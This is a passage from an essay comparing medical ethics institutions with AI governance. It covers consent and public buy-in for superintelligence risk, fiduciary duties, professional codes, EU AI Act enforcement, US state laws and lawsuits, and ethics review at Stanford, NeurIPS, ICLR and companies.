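Engagement can also fail when the researchers have little to offer. Steel describes trials in the early 2000s of a drug to prevent HIV infection. In Cambodia, sex workers demanded insurance that would continue after the trial. The US National Institutes of Health couldn't commit to funding this, and the many public meetings left participants feeling that the researchers were stonewalling them. Rumors spread, including one that the drug contained HIV, and the authorities canceled the trial. A similar trial in Cameroon ended the same way. Later research showed that such drugs do prevent infection, so the cancellations probably delayed an effective way to prevent HIV.

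Deciding whom to engage is also hard. Steel gives the example of a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Gay men outside the trial had an interest in it because it could change how infections spread among them. But resistant bacteria could spread to everyone else, so all of France had an interest too. For superintelligence, the affected community is everyone alive and everyone who might be born later, and no public meeting could include them all.

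Compensation, the last substitute for consent, suits limited and repairable harms, such as lost wages or stolen data. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Companies could instead share the benefits beforehand, for instance by giving poor countries cheap access to new medicines. That would make the exchange fairer in Hansson's sense, but companies would still need permission from the people they put at risk.

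### Public buy-in and opinion polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Both conditions are needed because the public can't make an informed choice until scientists have some idea what the risk is, and scientists shouldn't decide for everyone whether that risk is worth taking.

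The second condition is vague because the statement doesn't specify who counts as the public, how anyone would measure their support or how much would be enough. Häggström is a little more definite and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. But if 60% of eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. Although a majority can reasonably impose a speed limit on a minority, it is much less clear that it can impose a substantial chance of death.

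Polls from late 2026 suggest that the United States, at least, is far from strong public buy-in. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

A poll can't show collective consent or refusal, because respondents give an opinion without authorizing anything. Few of them have had the risks explained, and the wording of a question can change the result. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a ban, or may just want fewer chatbots in schools. Poll results also aren't binding, so a company can continue no matter how many people object. And a sample of Americans can't represent the rest of the world.

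Polls are still useful as evidence. A company that claims people would agree to the risk if asked has to explain why so many say they are worried. If a later poll found that most people were enthusiastic, developers would have a reason to seek formal permission through a vote on a specific proposal, with published estimates of the risk and a real option to refuse. Even a large majority in favor would not justify an unreasonable risk. Review boards apply the same rule to research volunteers, who can consent only after the board has approved the study.

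## What medicine has that AI development lacks

An ethics review board can stop a medical study even when volunteers want to join it. Until recently, hardly anyone outside an AI company had comparable power over its work. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the principles of medical ethics rely on institutions like review boards, and that AI guidelines borrowed the principles without the institutions. He argues that AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. By December 2026, developers were much more accountable under the law than in 2019, and their methods for applying principles had improved somewhat, but they still had no general duty of loyalty to their users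 and no common profession.

### Common aims and fiduciary duties

Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, even when they disagree about what health is and how to promote it. This makes ethical conflicts easier to settle, because everyone involved at least claims to want what is best for the same person. Law and professional codes reinforce this aim by giving doctors a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the patient's interests before their own.

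This duty demands more than care, because it also forbids a doctor to choose between safe operations by profit. A shopkeeper must not sell a ladder that collapses, but may recommend whichever safe ladder earns the most. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used cells from a leukemia patient's spleen to develop a patented cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that the patient did not own the cells, but could sue because the doctor had hidden his research and financial interests. The patient had a right to know about those interests even if the treatment was good.

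AI developers have no patient in this sense. Mittelstadt points out that companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that the people who build, buy and live with a system may want incompatible things. An insurer that buys a model to assess claims wants to pay out less, while claimants want to receive more. Weighing principles then means choosing between these interests, and a developer who sides with the claimants may lose the sale.

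Hospitals and drug companies need money too. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to profit. This is a good answer, but it suggests that medicine owes much of its advantage to law rather than to shared aims, and governments could regulate AI companies in the same way.

Company law has so far moved only a little in that direction. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. But a duty to balance users' interests against profit is much weaker than a duty to put users first, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

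The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", who may not use the data against those people. A similar duty would suit chatbots that people confide in. For example, a company could not use what a lonely user has revealed to sell them a more expensive subscription. But the duty would not protect bystanders, and loyalty to users alone could endanger them, for instance when a criminal asks for ransomware. Doctors also have duties to people other than their patients, such as when a patient has an infectious disease, and developers would need such duties even more.

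Beauchamp and Childress hold that the principles apply outside medicine because they come from common morality, the norms that all morally serious people share, and medicine only made them more specific. If so, developers have a duty not to harm people even if programming is not a profession. That seems right, but showing that developers have moral duties doesn't answer Mittelstadt's doubt that principles will change what they do. The argument is also stronger for non-maleficence, which everyone owes to everyone, than for beneficence, which doctors owe mainly to their own patients.

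### Professional history and norms

The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, told doctors to benefit their patients but left little room for patients to decide. Later versions gave more weight to autonomy. Scandals caused some of the largest changes in medical ethics, including the changes in research ethics that followed the Nuremberg trial and the Tuskegee study. Mittelstadt admits that professional standards did not prevent such abuses. They are valuable because they give people an agreed account of good practice against which to recognize negligence.

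AI developers come from many disciplines and share no oath or standard training. The two largest computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical. He cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Developers also find it harder to learn from their mistakes than doctors do. A surgeon usually sees the bleeding, while an engineer who chose poor training data may never meet the person whose loan application the model rejected. When hundreds of people have worked on a system, it may be impossible to trace a mistake to any one of them.

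Defenders of principles reply that this overlooks how principles shape a profession's culture. "Do no harm" gives a medical student almost no practical instruction, but hearing it for years affects what she notices and what she would be ashamed to do. Rules can't cover every situation, and they work better among people who accept their purpose. A doctor who believes in autonomy makes sure that a patient understands an operation, rather than treating consent as paperwork to be signed. New principles can also change a culture, as when respect for autonomy helped displace the belief that the doctor knows best.

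This is plausible, and Mittelstadt's own evidence partly supports it. He cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code makes no discernible difference to unethical behavior unless the organization builds it into its culture and enforces it. The defenders also accept the need for enforcement and want principles alongside regulation, so they disagree with Mittelstadt mainly about how much the principles add.

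Engineering schools have begun to teach more ethics. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, welcome the trend but find that the courses often have unclear goals and mix up personal conduct with questions society as a whole must settle. They want students to practice ethics as a skill, such as by learning to ask, when designing a self-driving car, whether it detects pedestrians with dark skin less reliably than others.

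The break-ins of July 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to tighten their monitoring. The break-ins might have become a turning point like Tuskegee, but each company revised its own rules, and no professional body drew up a standard for everyone. A developer fired by one company for recklessness needs nobody's permission to work for another. This has changed little since 2019.

### Methods for turning principles into practice

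At the bedside, doctors usually follow hospital policies and precedents rather than reasoning directly from principles such as beneficence. Ethics committees and professional societies have developed these policies and precedents from such principles and revised them after difficult cases.

AI guidelines had few such intermediate rules in 2019. Mittelstadt says that many of the guidelines' central terms are "essentially contested", meaning that reasonable people interpret them differently because of their wider moral and political beliefs. Two teams may agree that a hiring program should be fair, but one makes it shortlist equal shares of men and women, while the other makes it ignore sex and accepts whatever shares result. Agreeing that the program should be fair doesn't justify either rule, so each team has to defend its choice separately.

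Methods for building values into products existed, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. In value-sensitive design, for example, designers find out what matters to the people a product will affect and try to account for it throughout the design process. Such methods prompt discussion of values but don't guarantee that the finished product reflects them, and they take time and money that a company may prefer to save.

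Developers now have far more detailed rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution cover particular kinds of request, and researchers have built tests for sycophancy, manipulation and dangerous abilities. This is progress, but the methods are not proven, because each company interprets its own rules and the flawed GPT-4o update passed the tests OpenAI had at the time.

### Legal and professional accountability

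A patient injured by a careless doctor can sue for malpractice, and a medical board can revoke the doctor's license. But a software engineer expelled from the ACM can keep working. Mittelstadt thought in 2019 that stronger accountability for AI was unlikely in the near term, though the European Union has since strengthened it somewhat.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model even before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the other powers of the Commission's AI Office. The office can demand documents, order corrections and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up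 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Some of the Act's rules match duties that follow from the three principles. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, and since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation within its remit, and people who work with a provider can report one confidentially. Like a medical board, the office can punish wrongdoing, but its fines do not compensate the person who was hurt.

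Enforcement is at an early stage. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their point of contact to the Commission. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

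American states have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and should take effect in January 2027. Both laws make it harder for a company to ignore its promises or hide an accident. But they hold a developer mostly to a plan it wrote itself, whereas a malpractice court judges a doctor by what other competent doctors would have done.

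Lawsuits come closer to malpractice law because they can compensate victims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in August 2025. Such cases pressure companies, but they start only after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement gives other developers no standard of care to follow. A new EU directive will make compensation easier. It counts software as a product, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and does not require victims to prove negligence.

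Mittelstadt also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that governments license doctors but not the people who build systems to advise or replace them. None of these laws requires such a license. They regulate companies, which fits his recommendation that AI ethics should hold organizations responsible as well as individuals. Since hundreds of people may work on one model, a license for the company would probably do more good than one for each engineer.

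### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Laws and lawsuits mostly affect what companies do with a finished model. Ethics review can change a project while it is still a plan, though some kinds of review happen later.

| Reviewer | What it examines | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review board | Risks to research subjects | Before the study starts | Refuse approval |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Risks to society and to groups | Before the researchers get their grant | Recommend against funding |
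| Ethics review at AI conferences | Any ethical problem in a paper that a reviewer flags | After most of the work is done | Advise, and in rare cases lead to rejection |
| Company committee | Whatever the company chooses | Whenever the company chooses | Whatever the company allows |

In its first year, Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16 (39%) for further work, including all six for large grants. It eventually supported every proposal. One team was building an AI tutor, and the panel worried that software trained to keep pupils enrolled would concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The team promised to test the tutor with different groups of learners and to work with experts in educational equity.

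Another team wanted to use sensors to measure stress at work, but an oppressive employer could use the same technology to watch its staff. The panel settled for the team's promise to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper. That is a weak safeguard because an employer who copies the technology can ignore the papers.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. Among those whose proposals had passed the first time, 37% would repeat the review only if it was compulsory. This supports tying the review to funding, since these researchers would skip a voluntary one. Of the researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% said the review had influenced their design. In interviews, however, only four people could name a concrete change, one of whom was considering rebuilding a project around privacy. Most respondents thought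 the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits researchers but does not show that their projects became safer.

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI reports that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks were bias (80% of the institute's projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). One team was planning a model to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realized while filling in the form that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed the team for stronger safeguards. The team consulted officials and companies but found the existing guidance inadequate, and its request for more help led the panel to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Medical ethics committees similarly turn difficult cases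 into guidance for later ones.

### Review at AI conferences

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to include a statement on the good and bad consequences their work might have for society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers that year, rejected four of them, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

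Most authors wrote little. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words, with words for benefits more common than words for harms. About 10% of authors opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Opting out was sometimes reasonable, since a theorem may have no foreseeable use. Some authors did examine the risks carefully.

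The conference dropped the separate statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist that asks authors, among other things, whether they have discussed potential negative impacts. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors may sometimes answer "no" without risking rejection. The organizers hoped that authors would be more honest about their work's limits if reviewers did not punish them for it.

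Ethics review continued alongside the checklist. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers in 2021, and the organizers rejected one on ethical grounds. The organizers also gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a paper received ethical scrutiny thus depended largely on who read it. NeurIPS published a formal code of ethics in 2023, but its 2026 call for ethics reviewers still describes their role as advisory and reserves rejection for gross violations.

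An ethics flag also seems to have little effect on the research itself. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers at ICLR, another large conference, had flagged and that were resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. In 217 cases the authors made no visible change in response to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as removing people's identities from the data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

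Among the other 83%, some ICLR authors may have been right to change nothing. At NeurIPS in 2021, when two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both found no ethical problem about 35% of the time. Nishi and colleagues also could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. But conference review has a serious weakness in that it comes late, when a team that has already collected its data can hardly go back and ask thousands of people for consent. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences review the ethics of a project early and require authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit a paper. Disclosure would take very little effort and would stop authors from avoiding a concern by submitting to a different conference.

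### Review inside companies

A company's own committee can examine work that never reaches a conference. Microsoft's research division, for instance, considers how a study might affect communities as well as individuals. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy Stanford's method by linking review to something teams need, such as new staff. Computing power would be an obvious choice for AI developers, since no team can train a large model without it.

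A company can ignore such committees. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for a drone armed with one, although its AI ethics board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The resignations put pressure on Axon because the board's members were prominent outsiders with other jobs. Employees on an internal committee have more to lose, so they need the formal power to delay a project and protection from retaliation if they use it.

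### The dispute over review boards

Review boards already have legal powers, so an alternative to creating new committees is to expand the boards' role. Chapman and colleagues proposed in the *American Journal of Bioethics* (2025) that boards also consider harm to groups. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, share the concern but prefer separate bodies. They concede that wider powers would bring the United States into line with other countries, because only American rules forbid boards to consider the long-range effects of research.

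Their main objection is practical. Review boards are overworked, many members have little training, and there is no strong evidence that complying with boards protects participants. Boards are also poorly prepared to judge joint projects between universities and AI companies.

Waeiss and colleagues doubt that better consent forms would help, because people who refuse to join a study can't opt out of the harm it does to their group. An algorithm may also find a group that nobody knew existed, such as people who shop at night and pay their bills late, so researchers can't ask its members for permission in advance.

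The critics would rather make researchers responsible for ethics, with coaching from panels like Stanford's. They worry that scientists who rely on a board will stop thinking about ethics once they have its approval. They also point to the European Research Council, which can write researchers' promises to reduce harm into the grant contracts for ethically complex projects. Several of these critics helped create the Stanford panel, so they are defending their own model, but they acknowledge that reviewing thousands of proposals takes a lot of expert time and that a hurried panel could become another checklist.

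The case for separate bodies is stronger for AI, because widening review boards' remit would improve only the review of studies they already see, and most work on AI models has no research subjects. Chapman and colleagues' proposal would still help with studies that do have subjects, and it could use SACHRP's distinction between direct stigma and other people's later decisions. The proposal has the great advantage that boards can refuse approval, while Stanford's panel can only make recommendations. A separate body would therefore work best if it could withhold funding or, like the European Research Council, make researchers' promises binding. Only a law could extend such review to companies that fund their own research.
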